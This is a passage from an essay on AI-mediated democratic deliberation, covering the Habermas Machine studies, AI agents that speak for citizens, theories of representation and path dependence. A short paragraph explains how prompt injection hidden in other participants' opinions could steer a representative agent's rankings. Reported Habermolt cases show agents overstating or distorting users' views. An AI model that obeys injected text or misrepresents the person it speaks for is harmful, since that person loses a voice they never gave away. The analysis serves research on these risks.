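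To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

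The machine's lead over amateurs was modest. The comparison left out the criticism stage and tested only summary writing. A professional mediator also asks questions, notices who has gone quiet and decides when to change the subject. When 155 outside raters compared the statements, they found the machine's clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

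The criticism stage seems to have been worthwhile. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it for longer, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine used them for only some of the revisions. Participants ranked those revisions higher than the others, which means their criticisms had improved the text.

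### Whether people changed their minds

Participants also said where they stood on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference in size between the two sides, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points and an evenly split group scores 0. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants said their own view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had stayed where it was in 60.3%.

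Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions, with no group statement, and their agreement did not increase. They could not reply, ask questions or defend their opinions, although the paper's summary says that discussants "directly exchanged views". The experiment gives good evidence that reading a single text combining several opinions increases agreement more than reading the opinions one by one, but it doesn't compare the machine with a conversation.

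In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement had won. This suggests that much of the effect comes from having a mediator, human or machine, collect everyone's views and propose a common text.

To measure how much weight the machine gave minority opinions, the researchers used a program that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree". In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, matching the minority's share of the group, and 36% in the revised statements, apparently because of the minority's criticism.

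The participants' own views moved the other way, with the majority gaining support in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The majority may have had the better arguments, but people may also have conformed, since each member can infer from a group statement roughly where the others stand. The researchers found no sign that people shifted further when more of the statements they saw leaned towards the majority, which is some evidence against conformity but does not rule it out.

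Finally, Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which runs citizens' assemblies, had recruited them to match the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and covered nine questions. Agreement within groups rose as before. On some questions, different groups also moved in the same direction. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

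The researchers checked whether a slant in the machine's statements explained these shifts and found no evidence that it did. They called the event a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage, and no second assembly discussed the same questions face to face. The results therefore do not show whether 200 people who met and talked would have moved in the same direction.

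### An election before the vote

The Habermas Machine selects statements through a simulated election before showing them to participants. Like the earlier system, it writes 16 drafts and predicts how each participant would react to them. It then converts the predictions into rankings and combines these by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. A draft that would beat each of the others head-to-head wins, and near-identical drafts cannot split the vote. The machine repeats the process to produce several winners, and the participants vote on those.

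*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences among the drafts, whereas other systems ask for them directly. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. In the real election, participants choose among only the few drafts that survived the simulated one. They may rank all of these low, but they never see the discarded drafts, so they cannot choose one they would have liked better.

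A participant's influence on the simulated election depends on how accurately the reward model predicts her preferences. If it is less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, those people lose influence without knowing it. The essay discusses this danger and suggests letting participants see and correct the model's predictions. A participant who did so would be approving a ballot that the model had filled in for her, which comes close to what the authorisation view requires.

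If the model could predict perfectly which statement the group would choose, the real election would provide no new information and DeepMind could drop it. DeepMind could also stop collecting participants' criticisms if a model could predict them, and researchers have already tried replacing those criticisms with a model's. Each of these changes is a small-scale version of the perfect forecast case. How much would be lost depends on the value of having people perform these steps themselves.

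To write an opinion, a person must settle on a view and give reasons for it, which she may not have done before. Ranking the statements gives the group the final say over a text issued in its name. In Enoch's terms, this protects the members' sovereignty, though they can choose only from the shortlist. Writing a criticism is the closest a member comes to answering back. Her objection may change the text, but the other members learn of it only if the machine works it into the revision. The final choice lets the members keep the earlier statement if they think the revision is worse.

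A perfect forecast of the vote could supply the same information, but members would not make the final decision or do the thinking themselves. People who hold the participation view can therefore object to dropping the vote even when everyone knows what the result would be. They have less reason to defend the current procedure, because members never have to answer one another.

### Several statements in place of one

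A single statement may not suit a divided public, however well it is worded. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues proposed a way to produce a short list of statements instead. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives, calls their work a theoretical foundation for this research area because it guarantees that the list represents people's written opinions proportionally.

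For 100 residents and a list of five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The system first looks for the statement with the strongest support among its 20 keenest supporters, measured by the support of the least keen of those 20. It adds that statement to the list and sets those 20 residents aside. It then repeats the search with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

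The system guarantees that no 20 residents would all rate some other statement at least 6 out of 7 while each rates their assigned statement below 6. Suppose 20 cyclists were such a group, and consider the first round in which the system set any of them aside. All 20 were still available at the start of that round, so their preferred statement was a candidate with 20 supporters at 6 or above. The system chose a statement that did at least as well, so everyone it set aside in that round rated the chosen statement at least 6. At least one of them was a cyclist, which contradicts the assumption that every cyclist rates their assigned statement below 6.

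The proof assumes that the system can predict exactly how strongly any resident would support any statement, including statements nobody has written yet, and that it can find the best one. Fish and colleagues treat the accuracy of a real language model as a separate question for experiments. If a model misjudges the cyclists, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them, and a group with unusual opinions may be both the hardest to predict and the most in need of protection.

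The method can also describe a divided town fairly in five statements without bringing its residents any closer to agreement. A council that wants to know what people think may find this more useful than a consensus statement that hides the division, but it is only a starting point for someone who wants residents to work out a shared position.

### Whether anyone is deliberating

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published on BLOG@CACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that using the Habermas Machine is not deliberation. He imagines people sealed in separate pods who make policy by exchanging text with a computer. In his view, deliberation is a social process that depends on trust, empathy and mutual respect. He thinks much of its value comes from friction between people, since a participant's anger may show the others what she cares about. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement and endorsement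 but not whether participants came to respect or understand their opponents. Sætra therefore thinks the machine may have produced agreement on wording without addressing the underlying conflict.

He also worries that people will trust a machine's statement because it seems neutral, and examine it less carefully. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern in *Science* in 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as how the system ranks statements. If so, some of the 56% preference might reflect people's beliefs about computers. Participants' higher ratings can't show whether this happened, because they would appear either way.

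Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the role that the design leaves for people. Participants work alone, writing twice and judging what the machine has written twice, before a final choice between two statements. He compares this to a factory, where dividing up a job leaves each worker with a simple, repetitive task. He argues that deliberation should let people work out in public what their preferences ought to be, whereas the machine takes preferences from outside the process and looks for the text that best satisfies them.

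That last charge does not fit the evidence very well. People's views did move, and those who endorsed the final statement more strongly were more influenced by the initial views of the rest of their group. Palomo Hernández accepts that the machine may prompt individual reflection, but he objects that people are responding to a calculated text without justifying their positions to each other. So the disagreement is about how minds should change, and the measured shift of eight points cannot resolve it.

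He also argues that the machine must end in agreement, because a run without a group statement counts as a failure, whereas real deliberation may end with people discovering they cannot agree. He thinks the machine's name rests on a misreading of Habermas, for whom people who argue must be open to agreement but need not reach it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Alessandro Volpe makes a similar criticism. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

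This objection applies more to DeepMind's chosen objective than to machine drafting in general. A group statement can say that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and participants may endorse it as a fair account of a dispute. Designers could also instruct a model to look for disagreement. But they would then need another way to choose among drafts, because always selecting the most widely endorsed text tends to favor drafts that leave out whatever might put someone off. The essay warns that in very large groups this could lead to short, bland statements.

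*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, published in January 2026, defends this use of AI. Several of its authors worked on the Habermas Machine. The paper was presented at a workshop the previous April, before Palomo Hernández's article appeared, so it is not a reply to him, though it addresses Sætra's point about what people lose when they never meet. It concedes that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely missing from the procedure. But it considers keeping participants apart partly an advantage, because people who write in private may say what they think without worrying about how they look to the group.

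The main defence is that the machine could include people who would otherwise be left out of deliberation. In the essay's example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine finds common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level. A human mediator could not combine 1,000 opinions in this way, so in practice the alternative for most of those residents may be a survey or nothing.

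As with Leike's simulated minipublics, the case is weaker where a real meeting is possible. The process also becomes harder to check as groups grow, because nobody can easily verify a summary of 1,000 opinions, and one resident's point could be lost in any of the three rounds of drafting. Nobody has shown that the results from groups of five hold at that scale. The essay describes the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, amend or reject, and says the system isn't meant to make binding policy on its own. This answers the fear that a machine's consensus would end debate, provided that officials also treat the statements as proposals.

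It is harder to settle whether the participants deliberated than to settle what they did. They gave reasons, read a summary of other people's reasons and sometimes revised their views. A human mediator who carries offers between two rooms also keeps the parties apart. People don't usually deny that those parties helped reach the settlement, but they wouldn't say the parties had talked it over.

In surveys after the experiments, participants said more often than not that they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never reported unwelcome pressure. But they had signed up for a paid study. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They judged a description without seeing any statements, so some might change their minds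 after trying it. But if sceptics stay away, the statements will over-represent people who trust AI.

*Habermolt* argues that human effort limits how much deliberation can take place. A machine can combine opinions far faster than any human mediator, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes that AI representatives do this work too.

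## AI agents authorised to speak for particular people

Mira is one of 150 citizens chosen for an assembly on a new tax, but she works at weekends. Instead of declining, she spends an hour telling an AI agent what she thinks about taxes and public services. She reads its summary of her views, corrects two mistakes, and tells the organisers that the agent may speak and vote for her. Each evening she can read what it said, and she can dismiss it at any time and attend in person. On the authorisation view, whatever the agent does within these limits counts as Mira taking part.

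Mira has actually agreed to let the agent speak for her, so Dworkin's objection to contracts that nobody made doesn't apply. She also keeps the last say over what the agent does in her name, which Enoch thought hypothetical consent could never provide. But Lafont's citizens who authorise a dictator have given permission too, so the authorisation view relies on Mira's rights to inspect and correct the agent as well as on her permission. If the agent goes beyond her instructions, its act becomes hers only if she ratifies it, which means approving it afterwards, knowing what the agent did.

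### What representation involves

People have long made similar demands of human representatives. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin classified these demands in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she defined representing as making someone "present again" and found that people use the word in several senses. The table applies these senses to Mira's agent.

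| Idea | What it means for a human representative | How far an AI agent can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | She obtained her position by a recognised procedure, such as an election | Easily, if Mira knows what she is granting |
| Accountability | The people she represents can punish her, or she responds to their wishes | Mira can correct or delete the agent, but cannot punish it |
| Standing for others by resembling them | She shares their background, interests or experience | Partly; researchers can compare its answers with Mira's |
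| Standing for others by being accepted | They regard her as their representative | Yes, if Mira and the other members accept it |
| Acting for others | She advances their interests or preferences | Disputed |

An agent is hard to hold accountable because it has no career to lose. Mira could sue the company that runs it or stop using the company's service, but the company did not choose what the agent said about the tax. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) argues more broadly that language models can reproduce the way an institution speaks without speaking from a position that carries obligations to a public. Mira's agent could likewise produce a promise to answer to her without taking on any obligation to do so.

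The political scientist Jane Mansbridge offers a way round this. She distinguishes a "sanction" model of accountability, in which voters watch their representative and punish her if she goes against their wishes, from a "selection" model, in which they choose someone who already wants to act as they would wish. The selection model fits an AI agent better. But voters can expect a politician to be much the same person next month, whereas a company might replace the model behind Mira's agent overnight.

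The dispute over what it means to act for someone predates AI agents. Delegates follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, while trustees follow their own judgement of what would be best. Pitkin thought that neither extreme counted as representation. In one of her examples, a man attends a financial conference for Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones himself would panic and probably make the wrong decision. His representative has no duty to do the same, so good representation can't consist of doing whatever the absent person would have done.

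*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models that make decisions or recommendations for people. The distinction matters particularly in a deliberation, because no argument can move Mira's agent if it is a strict delegate, whereas a trustee may change sides because of an argument that Mira has never heard. Edmund Burke, who defended trustees, told his voters that Parliament was "not a congress of ambassadors" from hostile interests, but an assembly of strict delegates would be such a congress.

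### Same payoffs, different words

Jarrett and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned the idea of a good representative into something they could measure. They considered requiring an agent to say exactly what the person would say in every situation, with the same probability. They rejected this as too strict, because some differences in wording don't matter. It could also be too lax in practice, since small errors can build up as a discussion goes on. They settled on equivalent outcomes, which they judge by everyone's expected payoffs. In slightly simplified notation, their measure is:

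R(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω\*)], E[Q(ω̃)] )

- π\* describes how the real participants behave, and π̃ describes the same group with agents in place of some or all of them.
- τ is the decision mechanism, the procedure that turns what participants say into an outcome.
- ω\* is the outcome with the real participants, and ω̃ is the outcome with the agents.
- Q assigns each participant a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for them, and E takes the average over many runs.
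- L measures the gap between the two sets of payoffs. The formula takes the largest gap across all the mechanisms and payoff functions under consideration.

Jarrett and colleagues call R "representativity", although it measures a shortfall. A score of zero is perfect.

Suppose Mira and two neighbours are deciding how much to spend on a park. One neighbour wants to spend £40,000 and the other £70,000. Mira would say £10,000, because the park floods. One AI agent speaking for her also says £10,000, but gives the town's debt as the reason. A second agent speaking for her says £25,000, because the paths need repair.

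| Who speaks for Mira | Figure given | Result if the middle figure wins | Result if the figures are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | £10,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| First agent | £10,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Second agent | £25,000 | £40,000 | £45,000 |

If the only mechanism is to take the middle figure, both agents score zero because the town spends the same amount whichever of them speaks, even though they disagree and neither gives Mira's reason. If averaging is also included, the second agent fails because spending ends up £5,000 further from what Mira wants. The first still passes because neither rule depends on reasons. It could fail under a third mechanism, in which the neighbours talk before naming their figures, if hearing about the floods would have changed somebody's mind.

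So the measure counts reasons only when they affect the payoffs. It leaves out procedural value because a payoff depends only on the outcome and the participant's preferences, not on who spoke. If all 150 members of the assembly stayed at home and their agents reached the same result, the agents would score zero. Treating "Mira spoke for herself" as part of the outcome would include procedural value, but then no agent could ever pass. The measure also conflicts with Pitkin's view of Jones, because it requires his ideal representative to make a mistake that lowers his payoff as much as his own mistake does.

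### The test with written criticisms

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on Habermas Machine records covering 1,662 episodes and 2,290 participants in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five. They trained two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), only to write the criticism that a participant would make of the machine's draft. The participant's own written opinion stayed in the process, and the models could read it. For the final test, the researchers used 462 people whose answers the models had not trained on.

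One participant had objected that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. Speaking for this participant, the smaller trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft, which captured the nuances well. The larger one also agreed, but added that the tax should not be so severe that people left. This is much closer to the participant's objection, but the participant had introduced the point with "as I said earlier", so the model may only have had to repeat it.

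The researchers then gave the mediator the models' criticisms and compared its revised statements with those it had written from the participants' own criticisms. Untrained models noticeably lowered the participants' payoffs. Trained models lowered them little or not at all, even when they replaced everyone in a group. But a separate model with 1 billion parameters estimated these payoffs, and no participant read the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative.

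In a separate check, a larger model compared the revised statements directly. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, it made little difference which model wrote the replacement. They suspect that the mediator disregards unusual criticisms. If so, even a poor agent can score well when representing a lone dissenter, because the mediator would have disregarded the dissenter anyway.

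Jarrett and colleagues built these agents to simulate and improve decision procedures before people use them. They say they are not advocating the agents as "substitutes for human accountability in decision-making". The agents also lack most of what the authorisation view requires, because the participants did not appoint them and could not correct them.

### A platform where agents deliberate

Low and colleagues, in *Habermolt*, describe a public website of the same name that gives people those rights. A user's agent interviews her and keeps a *memory*, a document about her views that she can read and edit. It then works as follows:

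1. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those on which its memory seems sufficient. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews her on the topic beforehand.
2. The agent writes a short *opinion* on her behalf.
3. It reads the other opinions and may propose a consensus statement if it finds an important position missing.
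4. It ranks all the proposed statements. The platform combines the agents' rankings by the Schulze method, the same pairwise voting rule that the Habermas Machine uses.
5. The user can change or withdraw anything the agent has produced, and the platform then works out the winner again.

Deliberations have no fixed end, so new statements keep arriving after agents have ranked the old ones. The platform places each new statement in the middle of each agent's ranking until that agent reviews it. In the meantime, the result can depend partly on preferences that neither the user nor her agent has expressed.

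When Low and colleagues wrote their report, Habermolt had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations. They used the variety of opinions as a rough sign of whether agents were expressing their own users' views. A program converted each opinion into numbers and scored the similarity of each pair within a deliberation. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

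Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews, and the people interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. But longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran on their own software scored 0.747, so the problem does not seem to come from one badly designed agent. Low and colleagues suspect that where the model lacks information about the user, its general assumptions about the topic shape the opinion.

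Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give this suspicion a mathematical form. In their model, the preference an agent expresses is on average

λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ is the person's true preference, μ is what the AI assumes about people in general, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Telling the agent everything would take unlimited effort, so λ never reaches 1 and some of what it says always comes from μ.

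Their example is a couple planning a weekend. On a scale where 100 is the quietest possible plan, Alice wants 80 and Bob wants 30, so splitting the difference in person would give 55. Suppose the AI assumes 50 for everybody, and each of them tells their agent enough for λ to be 0.5, which puts the agent's figure halfway between 50 and what its person wants. The agents then give 65 and 40, and the plan comes out at 52.5. If Bob doesn't bother to tell his agent anything, it gives 50 and the plan comes out at 57.5, which is better for Alice than the 55 she would have got by talking to him.

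Chen and colleagues show that people on opposite sides of the AI's assumption have reason to reveal more, to stop the other from moving the decision away from what they want. People on the same side may rely on each other to explain. For the team as a whole, agents never satisfy preferences better than direct participation would, though they can still be worthwhile when taking part takes a lot of time. This is a theory about two people with one preference each, and nobody has tested whether users behave this way. Still, it shows why Mira's authorisation might cover less than she thinks, since she authorised an agent to give her views, but it gives views she never held where she told it nothing.

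### When nobody uses the right to correct

The right of correction is supposed to deal with such errors. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only 8 had ever revised one. That would be an excellent result for the platform if the other 83 had read what their agents wrote and found nothing to change.

Silence can count as approval when people know what they are being asked to approve, know that silence will be taken as agreement, and can easily object. Committee members meet these conditions when the chair asks whether anyone objects to the minutes and nobody answers. A Habermolt user may not know that a deliberation exists, let alone that her agent has joined it, so her silence does not show that she approves.

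Habermolt sends users a weekly email about one thing their agent has done. A language model chooses the action by comparing each one with the agent's memory of the user and scoring the risk that it misrepresents her. This could catch an opinion that contradicts the memory, but it is less likely to catch a mistake in the memory itself, because an opinion based on that mistake would match the memory.

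People who did look closely often found something wrong. Low and colleagues examined 12 cases in which a user had told an agent what it had got wrong, and in 9 of them the user saved a new version. About half of the complaints followed an email that pointed users to especially risky opinions, so these cases can't show how common errors are, only what kinds users notice. Some agents had overstated users' views, and one user changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others had left out half of a mixed position. One user complained that they couldn't even tell what the agent's text meant.

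The overstatement may be partly deliberate. Habermolt's designers instruct agents to open with a clear claim and to avoid "however" and other hedges, because they wanted the user's position rather than a balanced summary. A user with a hedged position will then sound more certain than she is. In another case, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded this in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

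Correcting an agent's memory also changes only the opinions it gives later. Those it has already submitted elsewhere stay the same unless the user finds and edits each one. Low and colleagues observe that this problem gets worse the more useful the agent has been. The platform cannot distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who has changed her mind. The difference matters to the authorisation view, because only in the second case was the earlier opinion ever hers.

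None of this refutes the authorisation view, which requires only that Mira be *able* to correct her agent. A person who signs a contract without reading it is usually bound by it. But if hardly anyone uses that ability, the agent's authority rests mostly on the original permission, which was given before the agent had said anything. Consent to an unread contract also seems more acceptable for a phone plan than for a vote on other people's taxes.

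A platform could get better evidence than silence by asking users to approve or reject a random sample of opinions. If they approved 95 out of 100, the platform would have some reason to trust the unchecked ones. It could also require explicit approval before an agent votes on anything important, and count no reply as an abstention. Both would take up users' time, which the agent was meant to save. Mira's agent has more authority to speak for her the more time she spends checking it, but lack of time may be why she didn't go to the assembly herself.

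The problem is worse in more ambitious schemes. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that would read all legislation and vote on it according to the citizen's preferences, and presents this as a return to direct democracy. Citizens with time to check every vote would not need an agent, so nearly all the votes would rest on permission given in advance.

Involving people more in building their agents may not solve this either. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people developed an agent to represent their energy preferences, received its description and could edit or delete it at any time. The paper's subtitle is *participation may drive overtrust*. If people trust an agent more because they helped make it, their approval is weaker evidence that it represents them well.

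### Proxies and elected representatives

Proxy voting may be the closest familiar practice. A shareholder who can't attend a company's annual meeting can appoint someone to vote for her, with instructions on each resolution, and the votes count as hers. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) explores giving this job to AI. The comparison supports the authorisation view most when the questions are known in advance and the proxy has nothing to work out, and less when the proxy has to respond to arguments or vote on a proposal made after the shareholder gave her instructions.

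A human proxy who goes beyond her instructions has also chosen to do so, and can explain herself and take the blame. Chen and colleagues point out that research on proxy voting mostly concerns how to choose a good proxy from the available people, whereas an AI agent has to be made into a proxy for one person using whatever that person tells it.

An elected representative has much weaker authority from any single voter than Mira's agent has from her. Many constituents voted for someone else, and none can edit the representative's speeches or withdraw a vote, while Mira has more control over her agent in both respects. Elections also force voters to choose between bundles of policies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of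 Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a rule that assumed people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side. Agents could therefore pick up preferences that can't be seen in a party vote, although predicting a choice between two policies is much easier than arguing for one.

Few voters keep track of what their representative says either, and nobody concludes from this that she has no authority. But journalists and opponents do keep track, and they have good reason to publicise her mistakes. One voter's complaint can also protect thousands of others with the same representative. A personal agent represents only one person. If Mira doesn't notice that hers has misrepresented her, probably nobody else will, because nobody else knows what she thinks.

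Attackers could exploit this through prompt injection, which Gudiño-Rosero also studies. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a text so that a model follows them when it reads the text. An agent that reads other participants' opinions before ranking statements is exposed to such attacks. Its owner might not check the ranking, and if she did, she would see only that it looked a little odd.

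### How people feel about being represented

The largest trial of personal agents so far suggests that many people would accept them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people in the United States to help divide an AI safety budget between four priorities. Everyone went through three procedures in random order, each on a different topic. In one, they joined a discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them in a discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

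Participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 with the direct discussion, 6.9 with the agent and 6.1 with the single AI. They rated the direct discussion and the agent about equally fair, with no statistically reliable difference, and both fairer than the single AI. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches answers to a questionnaire completed after each procedure. When participants compared the three procedures directly at the end, agents closed about 58% of the gap.

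Inaccurate representation was apparently not why people were less satisfied when an agent spoke for them. They generally agreed that their agents had represented them correctly, and adjusting for those answers explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction. The participation view would predict this result, but the result doesn't prove that view, because taking part may simply have been more interesting than watching. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". People also changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them, by 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4 when they took part themselves.

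The trial has a large gap, however, because it included no discussion among humans. The other four speakers in the "direct" discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment compared talking to AI agents with having an agent talk on one's behalf. Asked separately to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly, but they had not tried the human discussion. The budgets also had no effect on anyone, and people might care more about speaking for themselves when their own taxes are at stake.

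Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which every participant was simulated, to find out what gives an agent influence. Agents pulled the final budget further towards their persona's wishes when they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Speaking later also increased their influence. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence and Mistral Large the least. A citizen who knew this could gain an advantage over her neighbours by changing her agent's instructions or paying for a better model, without having a better argument. If everyone did the same, all the agents would write at length and resist compromise, and their owners might regret the resulting discussion even though each had authorised her own agent's behaviour.

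Citizens who authorise agents also cannot consent on behalf of the people those agents talk to. Suppose 140 of the 150 citizens send agents and ten attend in person. Mira can waive her own chance to speak, and she then cannot complain of losing it. But the ten came to persuade their fellow citizens, and they never agreed to address software that may concede a point without Mira ever hearing it. For the arrangement to be fair to them, they would have to accept the agents too, or Mira would at least have to read their arguments before her agent votes.

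## Whether there is a single answer to what people would conclude

What people would conclude if they thought an issue through may depend on details that the question leaves out, in which case it has no single answer. Defenders of substitution can compare a judgement that nobody has formed yet to a glass on a shelf, which would break if it fell. But the number of pieces would depend on how far the glass fell and what it landed on, so no single number is correct until someone specifies those details.

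The perfect forecast case specifies 150 particular people, six weekends and a vote, so there may well be a single result to predict. A forecast of what a whole country would think after reflection leaves much more unspecified. The answer could depend on the path the discussion takes, how much the forecaster improves people's knowledge and reasoning before asking for their view, and the rule that combines their views.

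### The order in which people hear things

Suppose the 150 citizens must decide whether to build a nuclear reactor. On the same day, they will hear from an engineer and from a woman whose family had to leave home after an accident at another plant, but the order may affect how they interpret what they hear. If the engineer speaks first, they may take the woman's story as a reason for stricter safety rules. If she speaks first, they may think the engineer is making excuses.

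Some evidence of such effects comes from shopping. *Study: Information order shapes bias* (2006), a news report, describes research at Duke University which found that consumers come to favour whichever brand first seems to be ahead, because they interpret later information in its favour. The researchers claimed that changing only the order of the information could dictate which brand people chose. Citizens who deliberate over six weekends with opponents in the room have more chances than shoppers to correct a first impression, so the effect on them might be smaller.

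The order in which members speak could matter too. Suppose 90 of the 150 privately favour the reactor, and members speak one at a time in a random order. Each gives their real view until one side is two ahead, and after that everyone joins that side. The first two speakers both favour the reactor about 36% of the time and both oppose it about 16% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two speakers are in the same position. The reactor therefore wins in about 36 / (36 + 16), or 69%, of the possible orders and loses in the rest, although everyone's private opinion is the same in all of them. Real people conform less than this, but the order can decide a close vote even when they follow one another less rigidly.

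The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same possibility about one person's values in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He imagines someone who will eventually read every book and have every relevant experience. This person might still end up with very different values if he reads a certain novel early rather than late.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a further difficulty, in which a person would prefer whichever of two lives she ended up living. A town deciding whether to build a reactor could be in this position. Its residents might come to value the jobs and be proud of the plant if they built it, or come to value the quiet coast if they refused. They would approve of their choice in either case, so asking what they would think after living with the decision doesn't favour either option.

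### Putting the same question to two assemblies

Organisers could look for path dependence by drawing several assemblies from the same public, giving them all the same question and keeping them apart. Researchers seldom do this. *Mini-Public Replication* (2022) describes replication as underused in research on deliberation. It Checks whether earlier findings about participants' emotions in the 2016 Citizens' Initiative Reviews, panels that study a ballot measure and write a statement for voters, also hold for the 2018 reviews. This doesn't show whether two panels would give voters the same advice on the same measure.

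In the virtual assembly that tested the Habermas Machine, separate groups moved in the same direction on some questions, which is a little evidence of convergence. But groups can move in the same direction and still end up on opposite sides of a vote. The assembly's groups also all used the same machine as mediator, so the process varied less between them than it would have with different experts or organisers.

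Even a clean comparison would need many assemblies, because random selection alone makes some of them disagree. If 52% of the country would support the reactor after deliberating, and members vote independently, two random assemblies of 150 will reach opposite verdicts about 37% of the time. If 64% would support it, fewer than one pair in a thousand will. Disagreement between two assemblies on a close question is therefore weak evidence of path dependence, but repeated disagreement on a question with a large majority would be hard to explain without it.

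The evidence does not show how often the path a deliberation takes affects its result. It does not justify assuming that every result depends on the timetable, or that a forecast of 96 to 54 would hold under a different one.

### How far to improve people before asking them

Anyone who forecasts a considered judgement has to decide what counts as considered. Philosophers have debated this mostly when discussing ideal-adviser theories, according to which what is good for a person is what an ideal version of her would advise her to pursue. For example, if she is about to drink bleach that she thinks is water, her ideal adviser would know it is bleach and tell her not to drink it.

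That case is easy because she already wants to avoid poison and lacks one fact. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between lives that would make someone into different people, such as a religious and a secular life. According to Norlin's (1995) review of the paper, Rosati makes two objections to advisers with full information. First, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. To understand how a blunt woman hurts her friends, for example, the adviser must feel for them, but the woman may not care what such a sympathetic adviser wants. Second, an adviser able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity might have no settled character from which to prefer either.

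Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply to advisers who know everything about the options, and may not apply to those who know only what the person they advise could learn. This distinction helps defenders of simulated assemblies. A citizen after six weekends of study is still recognisably the same citizen, so a forecast of her vote avoids much of Rosati's criticism, unlike a forecast of what humanity would want with vastly greater knowledge, as in coherent extrapolated volition.

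David Sobel adds that an adviser's views would change over time, leaving a person with many advisers who may disagree. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he also considers how one adviser could compare lives that must be lived to be understood. Living one life might bias her view of the next, so she would have to forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that she could then stay sane or judge the lives fairly.

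A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author applies these objections to coherent extrapolated volition. It suggests simulating versions of a person who developed along different paths, then letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, so that no version would have to live every life and forget it. The post also points out that an AI needs only a tolerably accurate estimate of what someone values, whereas a philosophical definition of value must be right in every case. But somebody must still choose the parliament's members. The post warns that if most of the possible versions had been driven mad, picking members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

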